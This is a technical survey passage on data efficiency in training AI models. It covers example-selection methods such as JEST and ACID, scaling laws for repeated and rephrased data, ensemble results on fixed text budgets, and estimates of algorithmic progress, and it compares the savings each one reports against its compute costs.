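To see how the method scales, Evans and colleagues trained ViT-L with a range of compute budgets. Small scorers saved compute at every budget. Evans and colleagues describe the scaling law as "shifted", but give no evidence of a larger exponent. They suggest that stricter selection, with scorers that use little compute, could test whether the hoped-for exponential gains are possible, but they discarded only half of the candidates in all their main comparisons.

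A constant 25 percent saving in compute lowers loss only slightly when loss follows a power law. The saving is equivalent to having 1.33 times as much compute (1/0.75). If it carried over to language models, the excess loss on a fixed budget would fall by 4.4 percent at Chinchilla's original compute exponent of 0.155 and by 5.0 percent at the refitted 0.178. For Chinchilla, that is about 0.01 nats. Halving the excess loss would take 14 to 16 separate improvements of this size whose effects multiply. The saving would still be well worth having for a laboratory about to spend $100 million on a run, because it would cut the cost by $25 million.

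### Choosing whole batches

In image–text training, the value of a pair depends on the rest of the batch. A picture of a beagle is easier to match with its caption in a batch of cars than in a batch of other dogs. *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called JEST that takes this into account. In a typical step, JEST draws 163,840 pairs and fills a batch of 32,768 from them in 16 rounds. Each round favours pairs that are highly learnable given the ones already in the batch.

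The paper compared JEST with a run that sampled 3 billion examples uniformly. The table shows what JEST needed to match that run. The compute figures follow from the paper's cost formula, in which the learner reuses its predictions on the pairs it selects.

| Candidates per training example | Training examples | Candidates drawn | Compute per training example | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
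| 1 (uniform) | 3 billion | 3 billion | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 billion | 4 billion | 1.33 | 89% |
| 5 | 1 billion | 5 billion | 2.33 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.67 billion | 6.7 billion | 4 | 89% |

Stricter selection keeps reducing the number of training examples, but beyond a certain point the compute needed for extra scoring cancels the compute saved. The figures also assume that the reference model's outputs for the data are already stored. Without them, a step with five candidates takes 4 times the usual compute, and the run in the third row would need a third more compute than uniform training.

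A variant called Flexi-JEST reduces the compute needed for scoring by dividing images into larger patches, which gives the model fewer to process. It also uses the larger patches for half of each training batch. A step with five candidates then takes only 10 percent more compute than a uniform one. Some of the improvement does not come from selection, since training with larger patches also helped the uniform baseline at equal compute.

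The paper's main claim is a tenfold saving in compute over SigLIP, a published model that trained uniformly on 40 billion examples. Flexi-JEST did slightly better on average after 4 billion examples, with 11 percent of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the reference model, which the paper lists as having trained on 5 billion examples. If the reference model is the same size as the learner, its training adds 12.5 percentage points, and the saving falls to roughly fourfold. Several learners could use the same reference model, but it has to be trained before the first one.

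These comparisons don't establish whether JEST steepens the scaling curve. The saving looks much larger against the 40-billion-example run than against the 3-billion-example one, but the two comparisons use different reference models, and the first also uses coarse images. The 40-billion run, SigLIP, trained a model of one size for a very long time. Such a model improves slowly towards the end, so matching even a small gain in accuracy takes billions more uniformly sampled examples. Measuring the exponent would require larger models at larger budgets, with the same selection method throughout.

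The choice of reference data also mattered a great deal. Reference models trained on a weakly filtered set improved the learner by 0.3 percent over uniform training, and those trained on a small, strictly filtered set improved it by 2.7 percent. JEST then needed no further filter on the main dataset, since selecting examples with the reference model in effect applied the small set's standards to the rest of the data. Removing the usual filter lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.6 to 69.4 percent with uniform training, but only from 76.9 to 76.7 percent with JEST.

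The learner outperformed its reference model, averaging 78.2 percent on eight tests, compared with 70.2 for the reference model and 76.4 for SigLIP. Its advantage over SigLIP varied by test. Full-resolution JEST matched SigLIP on ImageNet and beat it by five points at finding a picture's caption, where the reference model did better than both.

### Large models that select for small ones

In *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models*, Udandarao, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) use a large reference model to choose data for a small learner, reversing the usual sizes. They want models that need little compute to run, so they are willing to use more of it in training. The usual way to make such models is distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one.

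Selecting examples can have an effect similar to distillation. Let p be the probability that the reference model gives to the right match, and q the learner's. If the method picks examples in proportion to p, the average training loss is proportional to the average of −p·log q. Distillation minimizes a sum of such terms over all possible matches, not only the right one. Udandarao and colleagues' method, ACID, also favours examples on which the learner's loss is still high.

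They compared it with older methods on a small learner that trained on 3 billion examples in every case:

| Method | Average of 27 tests | ImageNet | Retrieval, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 60.1% | 63.6% | 42.4% |
| Selective backpropagation | 60.2% | 63.5% | 42.7% |
| Evans and colleagues, 2023 | 57.8% | 60.9% | 49.0% |
| Distillation | 62.0% | 66.1% | 47.3% |
| RHO-LOSS | 62.6% | 65.9% | 49.4% |
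| JEST | 64.4% | 68.7% | 53.4% |
| ACID | 65.8% | 71.0% | 53.6% |

The third row suggests that these results may not carry over well. In this reimplementation, the 2023 method improved retrieval but did worse than uniform sampling on ImageNet and on average, even without counting the compute used for scoring.

The comparison holds the number of training examples fixed, not the compute. With five candidates per training example, ACID uses 7/3 as much compute as uniform training, so its 3 billion examples take as much compute as 7 billion uniform ones. Udandarao and colleagues report that this run still beat distillation on 13 billion examples, so it used at most 54 percent of the compute.

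Neither figure includes the large model's compute, because its outputs can be stored and reused. For the small learner, ViT-S, the best reference model was a ViT-L, which takes about 13 times the compute per picture. Running the ViT-L once over a billion pictures takes about 1.5 times the compute of training the learner on 3 billion. The extra compute is reasonable for a company that will train many small models on the same data, or run one of them billions of times.

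This method is less useful for training the largest models. Up to a point, larger learners did best with still larger reference models, but a developer at the frontier has no larger model to select examples with. The method also helped a ViT-B learner less than it helped smaller learners.

### Equal time on language models

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested selective backpropagation and RHO-LOSS on a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. Each method ran for the same time on one graphics processor, and the table gives losses on unseen web text from C4.

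| Method | Loss after 24 hours | Loss after 12 hours, selection free of charge |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 2.10 | 2.21 |
| Selective backpropagation | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| RHO-LOSS | 2.16 | 2.19 |

Uniform sampling did clearly better at equal time, even though Kaddour and colleagues did not count the time spent training RHO-LOSS's reference model. Interpolating between the two uniform results suggests that uniform sampling needed about 16 hours to match RHO-LOSS after 24. Neither selection method beat uniform sampling on two other datasets, one of books and Wikipedia and one of mixed text and code. After 24 hours, all three methods had nearly the same scores on standard language tasks.

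The last column compares the methods after the same number of updates, ignoring the time spent on scoring. With scoring included, selective backpropagation would have taken about 1.7 times as long as uniform training, and RHO-LOSS about 5.3 times as long. Even with that time ignored, RHO-LOSS lowered the loss by only 0.02 and did slightly worse on the language tasks, so faster scoring could not have made it much better than uniform training here.

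Kaddour and colleagues also explain that earlier comparisons could mislead because a uniform run measured partway through, before its learning rate has fallen, looks worse than a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the same problem in Kaplan and colleagues' runs, and Kaddour and colleagues name the original study of selective backpropagation among those affected. The speedups of Evans and colleagues and of JEST are less open to this objection because they measure how soon the selected run reaches the uniform run's final result, which if anything favours uniform sampling.

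### The compute budget in fine-tuning

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, apply the same accounting to fine-tuning, where a developer adapts a finished language model to a task. Each method selects the data once, before fine-tuning starts. Yin and Rush trained over 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on all or part of a set of about 100 million tokens, and included the compute used for scoring in each selection method's total. The last two columns compare that scoring compute with the 6ND estimate for one pass over the whole set.

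| How the method scores text | Scoring compute (operations) | Share of one pass, 7 billion parameters | Share of one pass, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the task | 10^8 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Similarity, by a small network | 4.4×10^16 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Loss under a 7-billion-parameter model | 1.5×10^18 | 36% | 4% |
| Effect on that model's parameters | 8.3×10^18 | 197% | 20% |

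The last method compares the parameter changes that an example would cause with those that would help on the task. It gave the best results for a given amount of training data, but for the smallest models it takes about twice the compute of training on everything. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, the two methods that need little compute to select examples gave better results for the same total compute. The methods that need more compute for selection did better only at 70 billion.

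Yin and Rush estimate from fitted curves that scoring examples by loss is worth the compute once the learner is about 5 times as large as the scorer, and that scoring them by their effect on the parameters is worth it at about 10 times. The vision results are similar. Scorers that needed a quarter as much compute as the learner increased total compute, while those that needed a thirteenth or less reduced it. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer and learner, the method that used the most compute outperformed the methods that used little only when its scoring was shared across 20 different tasks.

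*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* tests whether a given selection method is worth the compute it uses. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) introduces a method that chooses both how many examples to use and which ones for a fixed number of training steps, so the best set can differ between short and long runs.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they measure. RHO-LOSS looks best when measured in training steps, worse in compute, and worst in hours on a single processor, where scoring examples takes time away from training. Evans and colleagues scored examples on separate machines and kept each update as fast as in uniform training, so fewer updates meant less training time.

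RHO-LOSS barely helped with language even when scoring examples did not count toward the training budget. One likely reason is the reference model. Kaddour and colleagues trained theirs for six hours on held-out text, whereas the largest gains on images came from reference models trained on a cleaner dataset. The 2023 image–text method saved up to 48 percent of updates with a reference model trained on cleaner data, but only 23 to 29 percent, depending on the test, with one trained on the same noisy collection as the learner.

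Label noise probably also matters. A wrong label on a photograph spoils the whole example, and a reference model can detect it. Web text has fewer such errors, but it has many places where several next words are equally reasonable. Each example in the BERT test was also a sequence of 128 tokens. Its score averages many predictions, some already learned and some impossible, so two sequences may differ much less in value than two photographs.

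Finally, the tests on language pretraining did not use a much smaller model to score examples, which is the change that let selection save compute overall for images. In both of Kaddour and colleagues' methods, the learner scores its own candidates. Their learner had only 120 million parameters, and a scorer that used 47 times less compute would probably not predict text well enough to be useful. A learner with 100 billion parameters could use a scorer with 2 billion, which would be a capable language model. Scoring would then take only a few percent of the compute, and the net saving would depend almost entirely on how many updates selection saved.

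## Experiments that get more from a limited stock of data

Selecting examples saves training steps but usually uses up raw text faster than uniform sampling does. A developer who is running short of text needs to get more from each token instead. The main ways to do that are to repeat the text, train larger models or more of them on it, or have a model rewrite it. All of these reduce the need for text by using more compute, and one of the largest savings in data increased compute use several hundredfold.

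### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. Their range was 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training runs to use the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

The date depends mostly on how fast demand for data grows, because the stock hardly grows. If training compute keeps quadrupling every year, and developers increase model size and data together as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, the text they need doubles every year. A training run of 30 trillion tokens would grow to 240 trillion after three years, the size of DataComp-LM's entire raw pool. At that pace, misjudging the stock by a factor of three moves the date by only about a year and a half.

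Good text runs out sooner, because only 3.8 trillion tokens of that pool pass the quality filter. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) that the shortage is worse in mathematics, code and less common languages.

### Repeating the same text

The simplest way to get more from a limited stock of text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* with about 400 training runs, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. On a fixed compute budget, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as an equal amount of new text. With more repetition, further passes eventually stopped helping.

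They described this by converting repeated tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones. If D is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of passes after the first, the equivalent is

D·(1 + R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

where R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. While R is small, each repeat counts almost fully. As R grows, the exponential term vanishes and the total approaches 16·D.

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh text | Value of a further repeated token |
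|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the corpus | 82% of a fresh one |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 37% |
| 40 | 14.9 times | 7% |
| No limit | 16 times | 0% |

Even unlimited repetition therefore reduces the data term in the Chinchilla law by little more than half. Halving that term with new data takes 11.4 times as much data, on the original fit. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code to the text could extend the supply by another factor of two.

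A known fault of the formula is that its predicted loss never rises. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning that it starts to learn the text's accidental details and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues saw this in a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, and they note that the 2023 study removed most of its overfitted runs before fitting the formula.

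Lovelace and colleagues put overfitting into the law. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes, and the simplest version of their formula is

L = E + A/N^a_N + B/(D·(1 + R))^a_D + P·R·N/D

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh. The last term is a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its text. P is a fitted constant. In the version that fits best, each extra pass over the text does more harm than the one before.

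They then trained the models that three different laws recommended for 500 million distinct tokens. The losses below follow from the perplexities they report.

| Law | At 10^19 operations | At 2×10^19 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh | 390 million parameters, 8 passes: 2.94 | 700 million, 10 passes: 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million, 6 passes: 2.93 | 950 million, 7 passes: 2.96 |
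| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million, 5 passes: 2.92 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes: 2.88 |

Doubling the compute produced a worse model under the first two laws but a better one under the third, because the extra compute went into training a larger model instead of repeating the data more. Training settings also affect how much repetition harms a model. Strong weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent.

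### What a larger model alone can save

A larger model learns more from each token, so a developer could save data just by adding parameters. The Chinchilla law sets a limit on this. At the best division of compute between model size and data, the parameter term is a_D/a_N times the data term, so the excess loss is

(1 + a_D/a_N)·B·D^-a_D

Now make the model infinitely large. The parameter term disappears, and the data term alone may be as large as the whole excess loss was before. The smaller amount of data, D′, then satisfies B·D′^-a_D = (1 + a_D/a_N)·B·D^-a_D, which gives

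D/D′ = (1 + a_D/a_N)^(1/a_D)

With the original exponents of 0.339 and 0.285, this is about 8.5. The 2024 refit gives 7.1, and the exponents that Qin and colleagues fitted to newer models, 0.283 and 0.435, give 8.5 again. Getting close to the limit takes a great deal of compute:

| Parameters | Data needed for the same loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.7 times less | 2.7 times more |
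| 100 times as many | 6.0 times less | 17 times more |
| 1,000 times as many | 7.3 times less | 138 times more |
| No limit | 8.5 times less | No limit |

The limit does not depend on A, B or the starting size, so it is the same at every scale. Larger models shift the data curve but do not change its exponent. However, the formula assumes a single pass over fresh text, so the limit does not apply to any gains from repeating data or using a different training method.

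### The comparison with human learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, uses this limit to argue that people learn in a fundamentally different way from current models. A person who hears and reads roughly 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is at least 50,000 times as many and, at the upper end, close to a million times as many.

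By the Chinchilla law, the human brain's larger size can explain only a small part of why people need less data than models. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. But even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data (Patel's rounding of the figure above), which leaves a gap of a factor of thousands.

Another explanation is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, whereas the parameters of a frontier model fill terabytes. Evolution may have found good settings and goals for learning, but the genome is too small to hold the learned parameters. Evolution also wouldn't explain why a model that has finished pretraining still needs so many examples of each new skill.

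People also see, hear and touch. Counting those inputs, Patel estimates tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would shrink the ratio to somewhere between a hundred and tens of thousands. Patel answers that blind and deaf people miss much of this input and are no less intelligent. That is a fair reply about any single sense, but it doesn't show that a person would be as intelligent without most of them.

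The argument is weaker in that it does not hold performance fixed. The Chinchilla limit compares two models with the same loss, but a frontier model can answer far more questions about most subjects than a person who has taken in 200 million tokens. Some of the model's trillions of training tokens go toward that breadth. The examples of single skills are less affected by this problem. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that, even counting 16 years of earlier experience, the teenager needs a thousand to ten thousand times less data than self-driving cars have needed.

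Patel concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve. A ratio at one point cannot show whether that curve has a larger exponent or only a much smaller coefficient, and nobody has measured how human error falls with data. The ratio does suggest that far more data-efficient learning is possible. Patel also grants that companies can profit without that efficiency, because they train a model once and spread the cost over billions of uses.

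### Unlimited compute on 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how much better a model could get if the amount of text were fixed but compute were unlimited. Using 200 million tokens of web text, they first tuned the usual method of repeating the data and enlarging the model. This soon stopped helping, as a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was about 3.75.

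The first improvement was much stronger weight decay. The usual setting is 0.1, and the best setting for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times as strong. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes all tuned for each size, larger models were better again, and the loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The exponent is three times Chinchilla's parameter exponent, but it describes only how quickly a model approaches the limit that 200 million tokens set. Kim and colleagues fitted it to four model sizes.

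The second improvement was to train an ensemble of several models and average their predictions. The models differ only in their random starting values and the order of their data. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size, possibly because each model learns only some of the useful patterns in the text and different models learn different ones. Large ensembles did best when their members trained for more passes over the data with less weight decay, so that each was slightly overfitted.

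The table shows how much more data the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method, on 200 million tokens | Equivalent data for the ordinary method | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.09 times | Trained |
| One model of unlimited size | 2.29 times | Extrapolated |
| Five models, 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times | Trained |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 5.17 times | Extrapolated |

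The headline figure of 5.17 thus comes from two extrapolations, one nested inside the other. The best ensemble actually trained reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. If each member made 16 passes over the data, as the paper's tuning rule implies, the ensemble took about 47 times the compute of the ordinary 600-million-parameter model with four passes. Training that model on 3.75 times as much fresh text would have taken only 3.75 times the compute.

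Kim and colleagues also tested whether the saving changes with scale by repeating the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. All the methods had data exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and floors between 1.89 and 1.96. The results cover only four dataset sizes, but they suggest that better use of the text lowers the coefficient without changing the exponent. Halving the excess loss still takes 18 to 20 times the data, so the full 5.17-fold saving lowers it by only about a third.

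An ensemble also needs more compute every time someone uses it, because every member has to run. Distillation avoids most of this extra compute. Kim and colleagues trained a single model with 300 million parameters on the original data and on text generated by an ensemble of eight models. This model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement and still beat the estimated limit for single models trained without distillation. When they distilled a single model into another of the same size, the second model also did better than the first.

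In a test closer to ordinary practice, they gave an existing model further training on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens outperformed the standard procedure using 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. However, the standard procedure used its published settings, so some of this gain probably comes from tuning and repetition.

### The NanoGPT Slowrun

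Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned the same problem into a public contest. Entrants all train on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and in the unlimited track the lowest loss wins almost regardless of compute. In March 2026, Q Labs reported that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Each model also ran some of its middle layers several times per prediction, which adds computation without adding parameters.

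That record took about 44 hours on two machines with eight processors each, or 88 machine-hours. By Q Labs' count, one machine-hour provides 100 times the compute that the standard model uses in a single pass over 100 million tokens. The ensemble therefore used about 8,800 times as much compute as that pass, while a single pass over a billion tokens would have used 10 times as much. Someone who already had the billion tokens could have reached the same loss with about 1/900 of the ensemble's compute, or somewhat more if the matching standard model was larger.

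The size of the gain also depends on a weak starting point. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, explain that the contest compares each entry with the losses of Nanochat, a simple public recipe for small language models. On that scale, a single model with the newer design gets a large part of the benefit from ordinary repetition:

| Training on 100 million tokens | Total passes | Loss | Nanochat tokens for the same loss |
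|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 3.802 | 230 million |
| One model | 4 | 3.365 | 400 million |
| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | 1.0 billion |
| *q0* | 256 | 3.003 | 1.2 billion |
| *q0*, larger run | 960 | 2.987 | 1.3 billion |

The first four passes over the data bring a fourfold saving. Going from four passes to 256 multiplies that saving by only 2.5. Kim and colleagues measured their factor of 5.17 against an ordinary method that already repeated the data several times, which makes it look smaller beside the Slowrun's 10.

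*q0* makes ensembles with less compute by collecting many models from one training run. The learning rate rises and falls every two passes through the data, and the method saves a copy of the model each time the rate reaches a low point. Each new copy also learns to reproduce the previous copy's predictions. The method then uses a small set of held-out text to set the weight of each copy. The resulting ensemble matched the eight separate models after about 56 passes instead of 256. That is a compute multiplier of roughly 4.6 in the data-limited setting, not counting the compute each copy uses to make predictions for the next one.

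The returns from extra passes shrink quickly. The larger run made 3.75 times as many passes as the smaller one and gained the equivalent of 8 percent more data.

These results exceed the 8.5-fold limit for larger models because they add repetition, ensembles and better architectures, which the Chinchilla law doesn't cover. However, they come from tiny datasets, and Q Labs calls it an open question whether the winning methods will behave the same way at larger scales.

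### Pricing repeated and rephrased text

A model can also produce new versions of old text, for instance by turning an article into a list of questions and answers. Qin and colleagues put repeated and rephrased tokens into one formula:

L = E + A/N^a_N + B/(D + η·D′)^a_D

D is the number of fresh tokens, and D′ is the number of repeated or rephrased ones. The factor η is the fraction of a fresh token that each repeated or rephrased token is worth. It falls as D′ grows, so η·D′ approaches a ceiling, as in the 2023 formula, but this ceiling drops as models get larger and as they have more fresh text per parameter.

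The ceilings in the table are calculated from the fitted constants and apply to models with 20 fresh tokens per parameter. Each ceiling is the most that unlimited repetition or rephrasing could add, as a multiple of the original text.

| Model parameters | Repetition | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 11 | 18 |
| 100 million | 8 | 7 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

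If this is right, either method saves less data as models grow, and rephrasing is almost useless for large models. The forecast is somewhat doubtful, because Qin and colleagues trained nothing larger than 600 million parameters, whereas the 2023 study trained models of up to 9 billion and found the same ceiling for repetition, 15, at every size. When Qin and colleagues fitted their formula to their two smallest model sizes and predicted the rest, the typical error was about 8 percent of the loss, which is larger than many of the differences the formula is supposed to predict. They also left out the compute needed to write the paraphrases.

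Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include it. A rewriter with N_r parameters spends about 2·N_r operations per token on reading the original and another 2·N_r on writing the new version. If a share q of the training tokens is rewritten text, the total is

C = 6·N·D + 4·N_r·q·D

where D now counts all training tokens. When the rewriter is as large as the learner, a rewritten token takes 10·N operations instead of 6·N, or two thirds more than another look at the original.

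In their first experiment, original text was plentiful and the rewriter was an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. The best share of rewritten text rose from under 10 percent at 3×10^18 operations to 32 percent at 10^22. They say this is mainly because rewriting takes a smaller part of the total compute as the learner grows, with less than 2 percent going to rewriting for their largest learner, which has 22 billion parameters.

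That learner reached a loss of 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the same model trained only on original text. Roberts and colleagues present this as evidence against the forecast that rephrasing stops helping beyond 7 billion parameters. The result is evidence that rewritten text can help a large model, but the gain was very uneven. The loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694 on code but stayed at about 0.83 on the web text of C4. The rewriter had trained on a lot of code, and its training had taken about ten times the compute of the 22-billion-parameter run. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the rewriter's data, which does not help a developer whose whole stock is running out.

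Their second experiment comes closer to that situation. Learners with 550 million to 3 billion parameters had only 5 billion tokens of original text. Each rewriter was the same size as its learner and was trained on one pass of the same text, plus 7 million tokens of sample rewrites from a stronger model to teach it the task. Learners trained on the original text alone began to overfit once the budget exceeded three passes. At every model size, a mixture of original and rewritten text beat the best result from original text alone. For the largest learner, the best share of rewritten text grew from 13 percent on a budget of three passes to 71 percent on a budget of 24.

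Rewriting helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but on general exam-style questions the original text was better up to six passes. Rewriting also helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from a different filtered corpus, which they take as a sign that good text gains less from rewriting.

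## What the record of AI progress shows about returns

Since 2019, researchers have improved language models' training text and training methods. They can measure how much compute each kind of improvement has saved by retraining models with the old and new versions. In one small-scale test, better text cut the compute needed by a factor about three times as large as better models did. Over the same years, developers increased their spending steeply and AI capabilities improved quickly, so people disagree about whether the returns to scaling are poor.

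### How much came from better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published model recipe (architecture, optimizer and training settings) and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered web corpus.

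They trained combinations of recipe and corpus at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations, looking for the best model size each time. Losses on different corpora are not comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests that are mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 operations, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 one cut the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7.

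Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times, so the two kinds of improvement seem to overlap a good deal. Patel and Han nevertheless call them mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations. A sum that fits well overall can still overestimate the score for the newest recipe combined with the newest corpus.

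A factor of 15 is less than the compute needed to halve the excess loss, which is 49 to 88 times as much on the two Chinchilla fits. The comparison is loose because the factor of 15 comes from test scores, not loss. Patel and Han leave open whether the gains from data grow with scale, so their result does not show that better text raises the exponent.

They also give reasons why data might matter less in large models. Their biggest runs used about 1/60,000 of Chinchilla's compute. Messier text harms larger models less, and larger models run out of strictly filtered text sooner, as the filtering experiments showed. Patel and Han add that the main benefit of better recipes may have been to make large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit that small-scale comparisons don't measure.

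The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a corpus whose 22 sources include medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and they expect coding tests to give very different results. Most of the corpora are also selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl, so the factor of 12 mainly measures better selection from one limited stock of text.

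Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data has had a far larger effect than most changes to models. But Millidge defines high-quality data as data that matches the tasks people want models to do, including the tests, so some of this progress may come from tuning to benchmarks.

### Estimates from the history of published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took a different approach, using the published results of over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that progress makes each parameter and each token worth more every year, and put this into the Chinchilla formula:

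L = A/(N·e^(g_N·t))^a_N + B/(D·e^(g_D·t))^a_D

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates in the value of parameters and data. The formula has no floor because the results were too noisy to estimate one. Since C = 6ND, the value of a unit of compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95 percent interval, 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of nearly 3 a year.

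Extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023 implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient. The compute used in the largest runs grew about a million-fold over the same period, and Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to scaling. Their method cannot separate gains from better training text from gains from better use of the same text. It also cannot show whether progress shifted the scaling curve or made it steeper, because the formula fitted nearly as well when they let the exponents change over time.

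In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained small models with one algorithmic improvement removed at a time and found that most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. A model with all of these improvements needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the recurrent network that preceded the transformer. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction.

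The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an excess loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times less to reach 2.5 nats. Gundlach and colleagues measured a compute exponent of 0.093 for the transformer, so it needed about 27 times as much compute to go from 3.4 to 2.5 nats. The LSTM must have needed about 100 times as much (27 × 29/7.9), which implies an exponent of roughly 0.067. Halving the excess loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the transformer's exponent and about 30,000 times as much with the LSTM's.

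This is the clearest evidence in the record that a change of method raised the exponent. It is consistent with the findings of Hestness and colleagues, because their comparison of text architectures covered only recurrent networks. The other changes to the transformer since 2017 have barely changed the exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these curves to 2023 compute budgets, about 1.3×10^22 operations. At that scale, moving from the LSTM to an early transformer would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data by 3.7, and all the other changes together by 2.6, for a total factor of about 3,360. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total when measured in logarithms. At 10^16 operations, the total might be only about 20.

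These totals come from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Ho's newsletter article, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, notes that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude in compute. Better tuning of the LSTM could also narrow the gap. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000, and better data may account for some of the difference. Fogelson has since explained that the paper does not claim that data must account for all of it.

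The available estimates of yearly progress differ widely:

| Estimate | Compute multiplier per year | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Recipes and text, up to 10^19 operations |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Changes to models, extrapolated to large budgets |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 (1.5 to 64) | Published models, before any further training |
| Ho's later best guess | 10 (2 to 50) | All training, including later stages |

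The wide interval in the third row comes from a later calculation with updated data. Ho also acknowledges an objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill that the 2024 formula assumes all laboratories are equally efficient at any given date. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

Like Gundlach and colleagues, a University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests this may be because researchers expected budgets to grow and so looked for methods that work well at large scale. With fixed budgets, they might have found other improvements.

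### Compute as the 20th power of accuracy

The case that AI scales badly does not depend on which of these estimates is right. In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. With Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent of 0.050, accuracy then grows as C^0.05, and turning this around gives

C ∝ accuracy^20

Making a model 10 percent more accurate takes 6.7 times as much compute, and making it twice as accurate takes a million times as much. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but in practice that power is rarely above 3. Ord compares scaling to brute force, the most naive way of solving a problem. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord argues that people in most other fields would see needing so many more resources as a sign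 of failure.

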